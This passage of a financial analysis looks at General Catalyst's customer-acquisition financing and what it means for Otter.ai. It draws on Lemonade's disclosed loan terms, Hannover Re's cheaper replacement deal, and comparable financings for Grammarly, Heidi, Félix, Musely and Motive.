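That is a good return, but most of it was unrealized. CalPERS had received only $8.3 million in cash, and the other $161.5 million was the estimated value of its stake. For a fund like this, the estimate depends on how many customers will stay with the borrowers, which is the same forecast the fund made when it advanced the money. The small cash payments aren't alarming, since a young fund often reinvests what it collects, but they make it too early to judge how accurate the forecasts are.

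The return is also similar to what CalPERS earned from ordinary lending. Ares Senior Direct Lending Fund II, which makes senior loans to companies, had returned 14.9% after fees, and a Blue Owl lending fund had returned 13.2%. If General Catalyst's fund is really taking the risk that marketing fails, its investors would normally want more than a senior lender earns. They may believe the risk is small because the fund picks its companies carefully and collects before the company does.

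The fund's return before fees shows roughly what companies pay for its money. If the fund doesn't increase its returns with borrowed money, they have been paying around 17% a year, after allowing for any cohorts that failed. That is above the 12–14% that Cummings's friend mentioned. Otter's rate could be higher or lower, but 17% is a more realistic starting point than the 12.7% in the invented campaign.

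### An estimate of how long Otter's money could last

Any estimate must assume a sales and marketing budget. Cummings writes that sales and marketing often take half or more of a startup's spending. If Otter's total spending is about equal to its $100 million of ARR, half would be $50 million a year, which is probably too high for a company with a small sales team. A budget of $20 million to $30 million seems more likely, and that range includes the $24 million a year that the smallest of the fund's typical customers spent in 2024.

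The estimate also assumes that the fund pays 80% of the budget (so total spending is $400 million), that Otter spends the whole sum on sales and marketing, and that the larger budget starts in January 2027 and then stays level.

| Assumed budget in 2026 | If Otter doubles it | If Otter triples it |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10 years | 6.7 years |
| $30 million | 6.7 years | 4.4 years |
| $50 million | 4 years | 2.7 years |

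The weakest assumption is that the budget stays level, because a company that succeeds with enterprise customers will want to spend more each year. If Otter doubles its $30 million budget and then raises it by 25% a year after 2027, the money lasts about 4.4 years, or about 3.3 years if it triples the budget first. The best guess is therefore three to four and a half years, so the money would run out in 2030 or the first half of 2031.

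Two of the undisclosed terms could greatly change how long the money lasts. If the fund pays only half of the budget, the money will last 60% longer, but Otter will have to spend much more of its own cash. If Otter can also use the money for product development, which Dina listed among its purposes, the money will run out sooner. Either way, repayment would continue after the last advance, for almost two more years if Otter's customers leave at 2% a month and for more than four if they leave at 5%.

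## Lemonade, the borrower whose terms are public

Lemonade is an American company that sells renters, home, car and pet insurance, almost entirely through its own software. It has borrowed from General Catalyst since 2023. Because its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange, it has to describe the loan in its public accounts, which include the cost of the loan, the share of marketing that the fund pays for and the amount owed. Otter left all three out of its announcement.

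### Three commitments worth $490 million

Lemonade's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter gives the terms. In June 2023 General Catalyst agreed to provide up to $150 million for sales and marketing until the end of 2024. It later committed up to $140 million more for 2025, and then up to $200 million for 2026.

At the start of each period, General Catalyst advances 50% to 80% of what Lemonade calls its growth spend, which is mainly advertising. Lemonade repays each advance in installments, with a 16% rate of return, and then keeps all further income from the customers the advance paid for. In the first quarter of 2026, Lemonade's growth spend was $54.3 million, and it drew 74% of that, or $40.4 million, from General Catalyst. A year earlier it drew 79%, so it has been borrowing close to the 80% limit.

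The headline amounts are borrowing limits, and Lemonade's debt built up slowly. According to edgar.tools, a site that compiles figures from company filings, Lemonade owed only $15 million at the end of 2023, six months after it signed the $150 million agreement. Lemonade (2026) put the debt at $206.4 million in its report for the second quarter of 2026. The table compares the debt with Lemonade's in-force premium, the yearly value of all its current policies, which is an insurer's nearest equivalent to annual recurring revenue.

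| Date | Owed to General Catalyst | In-force premium | Debt as a share of premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $83 million | $944 million | 8.8% |
| End of 2025 | $158.1 million | $1.24 billion | 12.8% |
| 31 March 2026 | $179.6 million | $1.33 billion | 13.5% |
| 30 June 2026 | $206.4 million | $1.43 billion | 14.4% |

General Catalyst had committed $290 million for Lemonade's spending through the end of 2025, and at that date Lemonade owed a little over half of it. If Otter also borrows in stages and repays early advances while taking new ones, its debt will probably never reach $320 million.

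### A 16% commission or a 16% return

Lemonade described the 16% as a commission on premiums in its June 2023 press release, but describes it as a rate of return in its filings. The difference between the two can amount to a lot of money.

Lemonade's average customer pays about $440 a year, so a 16% commission would be about $70. Suppose the fund advanced $150 to win that customer, and premiums from such customers fell by 15% a year as some of them left. If the fund kept its commission for as long as the customers stayed, it would collect about $470 and earn 32% a year. With a $300 advance, the same commission would earn it only about 8% a year. The cost of the financing therefore depends on the size of the advance as well as the commission rate.

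At a 16% rate of return, the fund stops collecting once it has recovered its advance plus 16% a year on the outstanding balance. With a $70 commission, it would reach that point on the $150 advance in the fourth year, after collecting just over $200.

The contract may contain both numbers, with the commission determining how fast Lemonade repays and the return determining when repayment ends. Lemonade paid General Catalyst $18.9 million of principal and $5.8 million of interest in the first quarter of 2026, or $24.7 million in total. That would be 16% of the premiums from the fund's customers if those customers accounted for 45% of all premiums Lemonade wrote that quarter. After almost three years of heavy marketing, 45% is plausible. But Lemonade discloses only "an agreed schedule" in its filings, so this is a guess.

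### Does the interest match the price?

Lemonade's accounts support the 16% rate of return. The company records the money as borrowings and reported $6.2 million of interest for the first quarter of 2026. Its debt averaged about $169 million, based on the midpoint of the opening and closing balances, so interest was 3.7% for the quarter, which compounds to 15.5% a year. The same calculation gives 15.3% for the second quarter, when interest rose to $7.0 million, and about 15.1% for the first quarter of 2025. These rates could be slightly below 16% because the midpoint is only a rough average and doesn't account for when money moved during each quarter.

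Interest is a heavy cost for Lemonade. It came to $13.2 million in the first half of 2026, one-sixth of the company's net loss for the period.

Lemonade was borrowing at 16% while it also had about $1.1 billion in cash and investments at the end of March, earning roughly 3.5% a year. An insurer can't freely spend what it holds. Lemonade had set aside $309 million for unpaid claims and had taken $614 million in premiums for cover it had yet to provide. Regulators also require its insurance subsidiaries to keep a minimum of capital. Paying for all its marketing itself would have left it with less spare capital, and selling shares would have diluted its owners.

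The borrowing also raises "adjusted free cash flow", a measure Lemonade favours. Lemonade (2026), in the results summaries on its investor page, reported $17 million for the first quarter. Its operations used $0.6 million that quarter and it spent $3.5 million on equipment, so its ordinary free cash flow was about −$4 million. Adding the $21.5 million by which new borrowing exceeded principal repayments gives $17.4 million. The adjusted figure therefore appears to count General Catalyst's money as cash the business generated, which would mislead anyone using it to judge whether the marketing pays for itself.

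### Who bears the loss when customers leave

General Catalyst says that it "owns the downside" if a cohort fails to repay. Lemonade's quarterly notes neither confirm nor contradict this, because they describe what happens after Lemonade has repaid an advance in full, but not what happens if the cohort never brings in enough to repay it.

Some of the wording in Lemonade's second-quarter report favours General Catalyst's account. Lemonade says that premiums from the customers General Catalyst paid for will continue to go towards General Catalyst's financing, while a new lender will have its own customers. This suggests that General Catalyst has a claim on particular cohorts rather than on the whole company. It leaves open whether a good General Catalyst cohort has to make up for a bad one.

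The phrase "agreed schedule" suggests the opposite, since General Catalyst itself criticizes ordinary debt for requiring repayments on fixed dates. But a schedule could be a list of percentages to take from each month's premiums. Lemonade books the money as debt, but that doesn't settle the matter, because American accounting rules often treat an advance as debt when the investor's return is capped, even if the investor could lose money. Lemonade's *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists a possible "adverse impact of the Customer Investment Agreement" among its main risks, but listed companies disclose almost every risk they can think of.

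The accounts for the first quarter of 2026 show no sign that General Catalyst has absorbed a loss. Lemonade's debt rose by exactly the difference between its new advances and its repayments, so none of it was written off. The most likely reason is that Lemonade's customers are paying as expected. If so, General Catalyst's promise has not yet had a real test at Lemonade.

If a tenth of the $206.4 million never came back from the customers it was meant to win, the loss would be about $21 million, nearly half of Lemonade's net loss in the second quarter. Paying 16% seems reasonable if General Catalyst would bear that loss, but if Lemonade would have to repay the money anyway, the loan is expensive.

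Lemonade seems to bear the risk of unusually high claims alone. In General Catalyst's general description, the fund collects from a cohort's gross profit, but Lemonade's second-quarter report refers to premiums. If repayments come from premiums, a year with many storms or car accidents would cut Lemonade's profit on these customers without slowing the repayments. Otter faces no comparable risk, because such events don't raise the cost of transcribing a meeting.

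### Faster growth, continued losses

Lemonade has grown faster since it began borrowing. According to its results summaries, in-force premium grew 24% in the year to the third quarter of 2024, 30% the next year and 34% the year after that, when it reached $1.55 billion. Lemonade says growth has accelerated for 12 quarters in a row. Its growth spending also rose, from $39.9 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $46.1 million a year later, according to Reinsurance News.

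Hemenway (2026), in *Insurtech Lemonade Posts $43.7M Loss for Q3*, reported that Lemonade lost $43.7 million in the third quarter, up from $37.5 million a year earlier. The loss for the first nine months narrowed from $143.8 million to $122.9 million. Since a growing company spends money to acquire customers before it earns that money back, the losses alone don't show that the marketing has failed.

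Lemonade's better evidence is that a customer's lifetime value has stayed at about three times the cost of acquiring that customer. The company repeated this claim on its July 2026 results call, according to StatementDog's *Lemonade Inc (LMND) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript with a Chinese translation. Some investors doubted it because growth spending was rising faster than premiums, which could mean that each dollar spent was bringing in less business.

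The accounts mostly support Lemonade on this point. In the first quarter of 2025, it spent $38.1 million on growth and its in-force premium rose by $64 million, or about $1.70 for each dollar spent. In the first quarter of 2026, it spent $54.3 million and premium rose by about $90 million, again roughly $1.70 per dollar. If the growth rate is increasing, growth spending has to rise faster than total premium, because the spending pays for new premium, not existing premium.

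The threefold ratio is still partly a forecast. Lemonade reports annual dollar retention of about 85%, so customers who pay $100 in premiums one year pay $85 as a group the next, after departures, price changes and extra policies. At that rate, a cohort pays only 39% of its lifetime premiums in its first three years. Lemonade first used General Catalyst's money to win customers in 2023, so it has yet to collect most of their expected premiums. Price rises can also hide departures. If prices go up by 5%, Lemonade could lose 19% of its customers in a year and still report 85% retention.

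General Catalyst depends less on those later years, and could earn a good return on Lemonade even if lifetime value is only twice the acquisition cost.

### What the financing can't take credit for

Lemonade's revenue grew by 73% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, more than twice as fast as its premiums. Much of the difference comes from reinsurance, which is insurance that insurers buy. Lemonade used to pass about 55% of its premiums to reinsurers, which paid a share of the claims in return. In July 2025 it cut that to about 20%. It now keeps about $80 of every $100 in premiums, up from about $45, an increase of about 78% that requires no new customers. Lemonade also pays more of the claims itself, so the extra revenue is not all profit.

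Premium growth is the better measure, but it doesn't come only from new customers either. The number of customers rose by 23% over the same year, and the average customer's premium rose by about 9%. Some of that 9% probably came from new customers buying car insurance, which costs more than renters insurance. The rest came from price rises and existing customers buying more cover.

Spending on marketing also doesn't reduce claims. Lemonade's gross loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, fell from 73% in the third quarter of 2024 to 62% a year later. This raised the lifetime value of every customer, including those Lemonade had won before 2023. Lemonade credits the AI systems it uses to choose and price customers, though insurers' results also depend on the weather. The improvement may not last, since *Lemonade posts premium growth but still losing money* (Cueto, 2026) reported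 that the ratio was rising in the third quarter of 2026.

Cueto also wrote that Lemonade expects its first positive adjusted EBITDA in the fourth quarter. EBITDA means earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, so Lemonade could report a positive figure and still not earn enough to pay the interest on General Catalyst's money.

General Catalyst paid about three-quarters of the marketing bill in advance. Without that money, Lemonade would have had to use its own cash, sell shares or advertise less. It had enough cash to fund at least part of the increase in marketing, so the financing probably made the marketing push larger and safer but is unlikely to account for all of it. No one can say how much slower Lemonade would have grown without the financing.

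### Hannover Re's cheaper offer

In June 2026 Hannover Re, a German reinsurer that already shared in Lemonade's premiums and claims, agreed to finance Lemonade's growth spending from January 2027 at a lower cost than General Catalyst. General Catalyst will make no new advances after 2026, but Lemonade will keep repaying the existing ones.

The new agreement has almost the same design. Each month, Hannover Re will advance up to 80% of Lemonade's growth spend, with a limit of $20 million per cohort. Lemonade will repay each advance from a set percentage of the cohort's premiums until Hannover Re has reached its return, and will then keep all the premiums. The amount outstanding can't exceed $150 million in 2027 or $250 million in 2028.

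The return is the interest rate on three-year US Treasury debt plus 5.8 percentage points. On its July call, Lemonade put the total at about 9.8%, which implies a Treasury rate of about 4%. The total is 6.2 points less than Lemonade pays General Catalyst. The lower rate would save Lemonade $9.3 million a year on $150 million outstanding, and $15.5 million on $250 million.

The saving will be smaller at first because Hannover Re's balance starts at zero. If it rises steadily to $150 million by the end of 2027, it will average $75 million and save Lemonade about $4.7 million that year. Lemonade will still owe 16% on its remaining General Catalyst balance. In early 2026 it was repaying $18.9 million of principal a quarter. At that pace, repaying $206 million would take almost three years.

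Lower interest rates explain little of the price cut, because three-year Treasury rates were also above 4% in June 2023. More likely, the price fell because Lemonade had become a safer borrower. In 2023 it asked General Catalyst to fund a large marketing expansion that it had not yet tried, and by 2026 it could show a lender three years of results. Hannover Re also knew the business from the inside and had a reinsurance relationship to protect, so it may have accepted a lower return than a lender with no other dealings with Lemonade would.

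Hannover Re may also be taking less risk. Its agreement includes financial covenants, which are promises to keep certain measures of financial health above a minimum, and provisions that let the parties cancel or end the commitment. General Catalyst's agreement has covenants too, but Lemonade describes them only as "standard". If Hannover Re can stop lending more easily or has a stronger claim when a cohort falls short, part of the 6.2 points reflects protection that Lemonade gave up in the Hannover Re agreement.

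### Why Otter's price could be different

Lemonade's 16% is the only published price for this kind of financing from General Catalyst. It is close to the 17.3% return before fees that CalPERS reported from one of General Catalyst's customer value funds, which suggests Lemonade's terms were not unusual for the fund.

But Otter's business is very different. Many landlords and mortgage lenders require tenants and borrowers to have insurance, whereas a company can drop an AI notetaker without breaking any contract except its own with Otter. Otter's customer records also mostly cover individuals who signed up on their own, so they don't reliably show how the large organisations it now wants to win will behave. Both differences should make Otter's loan riskier and more expensive than Lemonade's.

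Other differences could make Otter's financing cheaper. An insurer pays out much of its income in claims, and Lemonade's gross profit was 35% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Software companies usually keep a much larger share, so Otter might recover its marketing costs sooner. Otter could also have accepted a lower advance rate or agreed to cover shortfalls in return for a cheaper loan.

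Hannover Re's 9.8% is a poor guide to Otter's rate, because Hannover Re already did business with Lemonade and lent after three years of results. Otter is closer to Lemonade in 2023, about to increase its marketing sharply without a track record of doing so. The best guess for Otter's rate is between 15% and 20%. At 16%, a debt of $150 million would cost Otter $24 million a year in interest, almost a quarter of its last disclosed annual recurring revenue.

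## Grammarly, Heidi and other companies that took the same money

Lemonade is the Customer Value Fund's best-documented borrower, but it sells insurance. The fund has also lent to companies much more like Otter. They have published less, but enough to judge whether $320 million is a lot for a company of Otter's size.

### Grammarly's $1 billion

Grammarly sells a writing assistant that corrects and rewrites text as people type. In May 2025 it announced $1 billion in financing from the fund, without selling shares. Grammarly (2025) reported annual revenue of more than $700 million and said more than 40 million people relied on the product daily. Otter also claims more than 40 million users, but it hasn't published how many use the product daily, so the two counts may not be comparable.

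According to TechCrunch's *Grammarly secures $1B in non-dilutive funding from General Catalyst*, Grammarly will repay the capital plus a fixed, capped percentage of the revenue the money generates. TechCrunch also described such advances as "secured by a company's recurring revenue". If that is literally true, the fund could collect from customers Grammarly won years ago, and a failed campaign would cost the fund little. General Catalyst says it is entitled only to the value its own spending creates. The contract is private, so outsiders can't tell which description is right.

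Grammarly had a particular reason not to sell shares. Investors valued it at $13 billion in 2021, when interest rates were near zero, and Outlook Business' *Grammarly Secures $1 Billion in Non-Dilutive Capital from General Catalyst* cites an anonymous investor who said it had since become worth much less. At a valuation of $13 billion, $1 billion of new shares would have been 7% of the company. At a hypothetical valuation of $4 billion, they would have been 20%. The financing only let Grammarly avoid a new valuation, although Sacra writes that it preserved the $13 billion one. Otter may have had the same motive, since it also last sold shares in 2021.

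Grammarly said it would spend the money on sales, marketing and acquisitions. In July 2025 it agreed to buy Superhuman, which makes an email program, but did not disclose the price or say whether the fund's money paid for any of it. The fund usually pays for marketing campaigns, so it probably covered marketing that Grammarly would otherwise have paid for itself, which freed Grammarly's own cash for the purchase. In October Grammarly renamed the whole company Superhuman and kept Grammarly as the name of the writing product. Otter's new marketing chief, Alex Gay, therefore came from a company that has used this fund.

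The results of the marketing are much harder to judge. The $700 million figure dates from the announcement, before Grammarly spent the money. Neither Grammarly nor General Catalyst has published how much it cost to win the new customers or how many of them stayed.

Sacra's estimates give some reason for caution. Grammarly's daily users had grown by only about 7% a year since 2021, and cheaper consumer subscriptions made up a growing share of its customers. Slow, steady growth suits a lender because it makes customers easy to forecast. But an extra billion dollars is hard to spend well when many of the people who want a writing assistant have already heard of Grammarly.

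### What Heidi's $340 million headline contains

Heidi, a Melbourne company, sells an AI notetaker for doctors, the product closest to Otter's. It announced $340 million in financing in September 2026. Investors led by the venture firm Blackbird paid $100 million of that for shares. The Customer Value Fund provided the other $240 million and, Dina reported, received no shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later).

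The $900 million valuation comes only from the $100 million share sale. Companies usually quote a valuation that includes the new equity, in which case the investors bought 11% of Heidi. It is easy to mistakenly assume that the whole $340 million bought shares, which would make the stake 38%. Information Age's *Australia's Heidi plans GP AI agents, nears unicorn status* (2026) opened with the full amount and later credited the "Series C funding round" with lifting the valuation to $900 million.

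If Heidi had sold $340 million of shares at the same price, the new investors would have owned 30% of the company. Its valuation would have been $1.14 billion, because the valuation after a share sale includes the cash investors have just put in. Heidi would then have been a "unicorn", a startup valued at $1 billion or more, without any change in its business.

Pennic (2026) reported in *Heidi Secures $340M to Transition from Clinical Documentation to Supervised Agentic Execution* that the fund's money supports sales and Heidi's general finances, which leaves the equity for research, clinical safety and regulatory filings. This split is sensible because research may take years to earn anything and wins no identifiable group of customers, so shareholders are better placed to carry that risk.

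Heidi also uses the sales approach that Otter has in mind. Doctors can transcribe unlimited consultations for free, and Heidi then sells paid plans to them and contracts to their employers. Blackbird, already a Heidi shareholder at the time, wrote that many of these contracts began with clusters of individual users, or with managers who heard that their clinicians were already using Heidi. Heidi is now the sole supplier to NHS England Midlands and is installing its software in every emergency department in New Zealand.

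Comparing Otter with Heidi makes Otter look better than it should in one respect. Doctors have to write notes on their patients, so a hospital that cancels Heidi still needs to get them written, whereas most businesses can hold a meeting without a written record. Even so, Heidi reports "enterprise activation" of only about 62%. If this is the share of covered staff who use the product, more than a third of seats are unused, and hospitals may buy fewer when they renew.

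General Catalyst says it collects from gross profit, but Dina described the payments from Heidi as a share of revenue, and TechCrunch described Grammarly's the same way. The difference matters for AI companies because their computing costs can rise quickly. Sacra points out that when doctors record more consultations, Heidi's costs go up but its subscription income doesn't.

Suppose the customers Heidi wins with the fund's money pay $1 million a month and cost $300,000 to serve. If the fund takes half the revenue, it collects $500,000 and Heidi keeps $200,000. If the cost of serving them rises to $500,000, the fund still collects $500,000 and Heidi keeps nothing. Under a contract based on gross profit, the fund would collect the same $500,000 at the original cost by taking five-sevenths of the $700,000 gross profit. At the higher cost, that share would give the fund $357,000 and Heidi $143,000.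 Otter pays for computing on every meeting it transcribes, so a contract based on revenue would expose it to the same problem.

Félix, a Miami company that lets people send money to Latin America through WhatsApp, announced a similar mix of equity and debt three weeks before Heidi. *Félix Raised $200 Million in a Series C Anchored by a16z Equity* (2026) reported $87 million of equity, led by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, and $113 million of debt from the Customer Value Fund. Félix called the full $200 million its Series C, whereas Heidi used the term only for its share sale. Félix's valuation roughly tripled, but the company did not publish the exact valuation or its revenue.

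At both companies, investors bought shares knowing that the fund would collect first from the revenue of the customers it had paid to acquire. These investors lose money if the company as a whole does badly, so their willingness to buy is a second opinion on the business, which Otter lacks.

### Why Musely's founder chose to borrow

Musely sells prescription skin, hair and menopause treatments online. In May 2026 it announced more than $360 million from the fund, nine times the roughly $40 million it had previously raised from investors.

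Musely didn't need the money. Its chief executive, Jack Jia, told TechCrunch that the company had for years produced more cash than it used, and that General Catalyst had approached it first. According to *Musely secures $360M from General Catalyst without giving up equity*, Jia had repeatedly turned down venture investors to avoid reducing his stake.

Jia's preference for borrowing over selling shares makes sense if the company keeps growing. BeautyMatter's *Musely Secures $360 Million from General Catalyst* (2026) reported revenue growth of about 50% a year. If Musely's value grew at that rate, shares sold for $100 million would be worth $760 million after five years. If Musely instead borrowed $100 million at 17% a year and repaid it all after five years, it would owe $219 million. That rate is roughly what CalPERS's figures suggest the fund earns before fees. At 10% growth, the shares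 would be worth only $161 million, and the loan would cost more.

Likewise, if Otter's financing costs 17%, the company's value must grow by more than 17% a year for its owners to do better than they would have by selling shares. They also get some protection if the marketing fails and the fund bears part of the loss. Otter's growth has probably slowed since early 2025, so the financing is less clearly a good deal for Liang than for Jia.

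BeautyMatter also reported that the fund's terms were better than those of a standard bank loan. General Catalyst concedes that debt can be cheaper, so the advantage was probably in the repayment conditions. Tech Observer describes repayment as a fixed, capped percentage of the revenue that the money produces, so Musely's payments fall if its new customers leave, unlike the payments on a bank loan. A bank also might not lend $360 million to a skincare company.

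### Motive's loan in place of a stock market listing

Motive's financing of more than $1.3 billion is the largest of the group. Unlike Musely, Motive was losing money. When it filed for a stock market listing in December 2025, the filing showed that it had lost $138.5 million on revenue of $327.3 million in the first nine months of that year, according to Bloomberg's *Google-Backed Fleet Tracking Firm Motive Files Publicly for IPO* (2025). The loss was 42% of revenue, the same as a year earlier.

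The fund has backed both a company that produced spare cash and one with heavy losses, so its willingness to lend to Otter is very weak evidence about whether Otter is profitable.

Motive's large customers make it attractive to a lender. Motive (2026) said that recurring revenue from customers paying more than $100,000 a year had grown by nearly 60%, and that their net revenue retention was above 120%. For every $100 these customers paid a year earlier, the group now pays more than $120, even after some have left. Revenue from a cohort like that grows each year and quickly repays its advance.

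These customers accounted for 37% of Motive's ARR in September 2025, according to Quartr's *Motive Technologies (MTVE) Registration Filing summary* (2025). Growth of nearly 60% in that group would explain roughly three-quarters of the company's 30% growth. Some of the group's growth comes from customers crossing the threshold, since one whose bill rises from $90,000 to $110,000 adds the full $110,000. Still, Motive already had a large, growing enterprise business when it borrowed, whereas Otter is borrowing to build one and has published no retention figures.

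Tunguz, a venture investor who analysed the filing, put Motive's last private valuation at $2.85 billion. If Motive had instead sold $1.3 billion of new shares at that valuation, its owners would have given up 31% of the company. Motive's chief executive, Shoaib Makani, told FreightWaves that the financing lets it "continue to operate privately" while investing heavily.

But the loan could also be expensive. At the 16% that Lemonade pays, interest on the full $1.3 billion would be $208 million a year, more than Motive's net loss of $153 million in 2024. Motive will presumably draw the money gradually, or pay a lower rate. It also had about $300 million of ordinary term loans, according to Tunguz, and hasn't said whether it will repay them.

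Motive plans to spend part of the financing on its AI products, and Grammarly similarly planned acquisitions. Otter's mention of product development fits this pattern. Borrowers apparently describe everything the financing lets them afford, including things the fund may not pay for directly.

### How large Otter's financing is by comparison

The table lists the companies in order of announcement and shows each one's money from the fund divided by its latest known revenue. Revenue means annual recurring revenue for Motive, Heidi and Otter, and annual revenue for Grammarly.

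| Company | Announced | From the fund | Equity sold alongside | Latest known revenue | Financing divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly | May 2025 | $1 billion | None | Over $700 million (May 2025) | About 1.4 |
| Musely | May 2026 | Over $360 million | None | Not published | Unknown |
| Félix | September 2026 | $113 million | $87 million | Not published | Unknown |
| Motive | September 2026 | Over $1.3 billion | None | Over $600 million (September 2026) | About 2.2 |
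| Heidi | September 2026 | $240 million | $100 million | $50 million (spring 2026) | 4.8 |
| Otter | October 2026 | $320 million | None | $100 million (March 2025) | 3.2 |

Otter's ratio of financing to ARR is more than twice Grammarly's, but it uses a revenue figure that was 19 months old when Otter announced the deal. Otter would need ARR of $224 million to match Grammarly's ratio. It would probably have announced passing $200 million, so its true ratio is most likely between 1.6 and 3.2.

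Heidi's ratio of 4.8 is also too high. Sacra estimated its ARR at $35.5 million at the end of 2025 and says it reached $50 million in March, while Pennic dates the $50 million to April. If Heidi kept adding revenue at the pace either date implies, its ARR was $68 million to $79 million by the time of the deal, which makes the ratio 3.0 to 3.5. Otter's financing is large for its revenue, but not out of line with what the fund gave Heidi, another AI notetaker.

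The ratio also compares several years of financing with one year of revenue. MultiLingual's *Grammarly Secures $1B in Grammarly AI Platform Financing* likened Grammarly's deal to a credit line, which a company draws on as needed. Lemonade also borrowed this way.

If Grammarly spent 30% of its revenue on sales and marketing and the fund paid 80% of that, Grammarly would draw $168 million a year, about a quarter of its revenue, and the $1 billion would last about six years. If Otter doubled a budget of $30 million and got the same 80%, it would draw $48 million in the first year, about half of its last disclosed ARR. Both budgets are guesses, but on these numbers Otter's bet is about twice as large relative to its size.

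If General Catalyst's description is right, however, only revenue from new customers repays the fund. Suppose each company repays $1.11 for every dollar advanced, as the company in the invented $10 million campaign did at 2% churn, and has Motive's gross margin of 70%. Otter's new customers would have to bring in about $510 million of revenue to repay all $320 million, which is five years of its last disclosed revenue. Grammarly's would have to bring in almost $1.6 billion, or 2.3 years of its revenue. Otter's business therefore has to change much more than Grammarly's to repay the loan.

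Otter has one clear advantage in its small staff. It reached $100 million of ARR with fewer than 200 employees, or more than $500,000 each. Tunguz calculated $111,000 per employee at Motive, and Heidi's $50 million works out to about $83,000 for each of its nearly 600 employees. With costs that low, Otter can survive a bad year of marketing more easily than its ratio suggests, at least until it hires a large sales team.

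### Why a failed loan might never make the news

Grammarly, Heidi, Félix, Musely and Motive have all said how much money they got, but none has published how much it has paid back. Companies announce these deals on the day they sign them, before anyone knows whether the marketing will work, and make no similar announcement when the deals end. If a cohort falls short, the fund can stop making advances, and neither side has any reason to publicize it.

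The fund had backed close to 50 companies by mid-2025, according to the Nigerian news site Techeconomy. If ten of them had repaid late or not at all, the public record might not show it. CalPERS's reported returns are a partial check, since ten large failures would have lowered them, but most of those returns are still estimates.

If Motive had gone public, it would have had to publish accounts like Lemonade's. The financing made the listing unnecessary, which removed the best chance of seeing how a second large borrower is doing.

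Good results from these companies wouldn't be enough to show that the financing helped, because the fund picks businesses that are already doing well. Musely was growing by 50% a year before it took the money. If it grows by 50% next year, the financing may have added nothing, or it may have prevented a slowdown.

Heidi will probably be the first useful comparison for Otter. It sells a similar product in a similar way, and the first customers it wins with the fund's money will start coming up for annual renewal in late 2027. Heidi has sold shares twice in the past 14 months. If it sells more, new investors will look at how many of the customers won with the fund's money have stayed before they agree on a price.

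## Whether Otter can turn its users into enterprise customers

Otter hopes to win companies the way Heidi won hospitals, through people who already use the product. But it has little experience selling to employers, and Zoom, Microsoft and Google now build note-taking into their meeting software.

### What it costs to win a user and a company

According to Sacra's *Otter*, Otter spends only about $0.32 to win each new individual user, and each appearance of its bot puts it in front of about 7.5 people who haven't seen it before. The 7.5 figure seems high, since many meetings are smaller than that and colleagues soon recognise the bot.

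Only about 3% of users pay, so acquiring a paying customer costs roughly $11 at that rate. A paying customer brings in an average of $133 a year, so at a 75% gross margin, the middle of Sacra's range, Otter recovers that cost in about six weeks.

Otter probably spent more than $0.32 to acquire each user. It added about 10 million users in the year to March 2026, which would have cost $3.2 million at that rate, hardly enough to pay a small marketing team and buy advertising. If Otter spent $20 million, it paid $67 to acquire each paying customer and recovered that in eight months, which is still a good result.

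Selling to a company costs far more than signing up an individual user. CostBench's *All Otter.ai Plans & Pricing* puts the median Otter contract at $18,000 a year, based on eight deals recorded by Vendr, a service that helps companies buy software. That would cover 75 people at the Business plan's price. If a salesperson costs Otter $250,000 a year, including support staff, and signs 20 such contracts a year, each contract costs $12,500 to win and pays back in 11 months. If the salesperson signs only ten, payback takes 22 months.

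Liang intends to double enterprise revenue in 2027, which would be hard with contracts of this size. Starting from $20 million, Otter would need about 1,100 new contracts, or 55 salespeople signing 20 each. The whole company had fewer than 200 employees in March 2025. If each contract covered 1,000 people at $150 a head, Otter would need only 133. Eight deals are too few to establish the typical contract size, but this difference would help explain why Otter wants to sign whole companies rather than small teams.

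### What employers want to control

Many companies contact Otter after finding that "hundreds, sometimes even thousands" of their employees use it, Liang said in UC Today's *The AI Colleague Who Never Forgets* (2025). The article attributes their interest more to anxiety than to enthusiasm for AI. Staff have been sending recordings of internal meetings to an outside company, often through personal accounts that the employer can't inspect or close. A salesperson who leaves may take the transcripts of customer calls with them.

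A company contract deals with this mainly by giving the employer control over accounts. Single sign-on makes employees log in through their work account, so disabling that account also locks them out of the notetaker. A standard called SCIM lets the employer's systems create and remove notetaker accounts as people join and leave. Granola, a rival notetaker, also has "domain capture", which steers anyone with a company email address into the company's workspace. Such a feature is especially valuable to a seller like Otter, whose users already work at the company but have separate accounts.

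The employer's security staff also have to approve Otter. According to TechIntelPro, Otter has a SOC 2 Type II certification, for which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls over several months. In 2025 it added compliance with HIPAA, the American law on medical privacy. Customers can choose how long Otter keeps audio, transcripts and summaries.

These features help Otter pass the review, but they don't set it apart. *Learn about the Fireflies Enterprise plan* lists single sign-on, SCIM and compliance controls for Fireflies, another competitor.

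An employer that discovers its employees using Otter can also ban it or choose another product. Ohio State's *Otter.ai and Your Privacy* (2025) discusses a privacy lawsuit against the company and acknowledges "a known Otter.ai presence" at the university.

### The new sales and marketing chiefs

Scannell, the chief revenue officer, runs sales, partnerships and customer support after the sale. According to *Otter.ai Appoints Kenny Scannell as Chief Revenue Officer to Accelerate Global Growth*, he previously led sales at the software company Rocketlane and managed Zoom's webinar and events products. His time at Zoom should help, because he saw how one of Otter's largest competitors sells extra products to companies.

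Alex Gay became Otter's chief marketing officer in August 2026. At Superhuman, he led product and corporate marketing while the company changed its name from Grammarly and added AI agents, according to *Otter.ai Names Alex Gay Chief Marketing Officer*. Otter must similarly persuade people who know it for transcripts that it now sells a broader product.

Otter has tried a similar push before. *Otter.ai Raises $50 Million Series B Led by Spectrum Equity* (2021) announced a new marketing chief, Kurt Apen, and a plan to triple the company's headcount that year, partly to expand sales. Four years later, Otter was still a small company whose paying users were probably mostly individuals. It now has more than six times as much money, but the result of the 2021 plan is a reason to wait for signed contracts before treating the new managers as evidence of change.

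### How the searchable store works

Otter's main product for companies is now what it calls a Conversational Knowledge Engine, a searchable store of everything people say in meetings. Before Otter used that name, Axios' *Otter releases new features for its AI meeting assistant* (2024) described a feature that searched a user's whole meeting history.

Otter first transcribes a call using a bot or its desktop app. According to *Otter.ai Evolves from AI Notetaker to Create $100B Enterprise Conversational Knowledge Engine*, the software then connects the transcripts in a knowledge graph, a database that links each decision to the people who made it, the surrounding discussion and the work that depends on it. Employees can ask questions of the database through a chat window or have Otter start follow-up work when a call ends.

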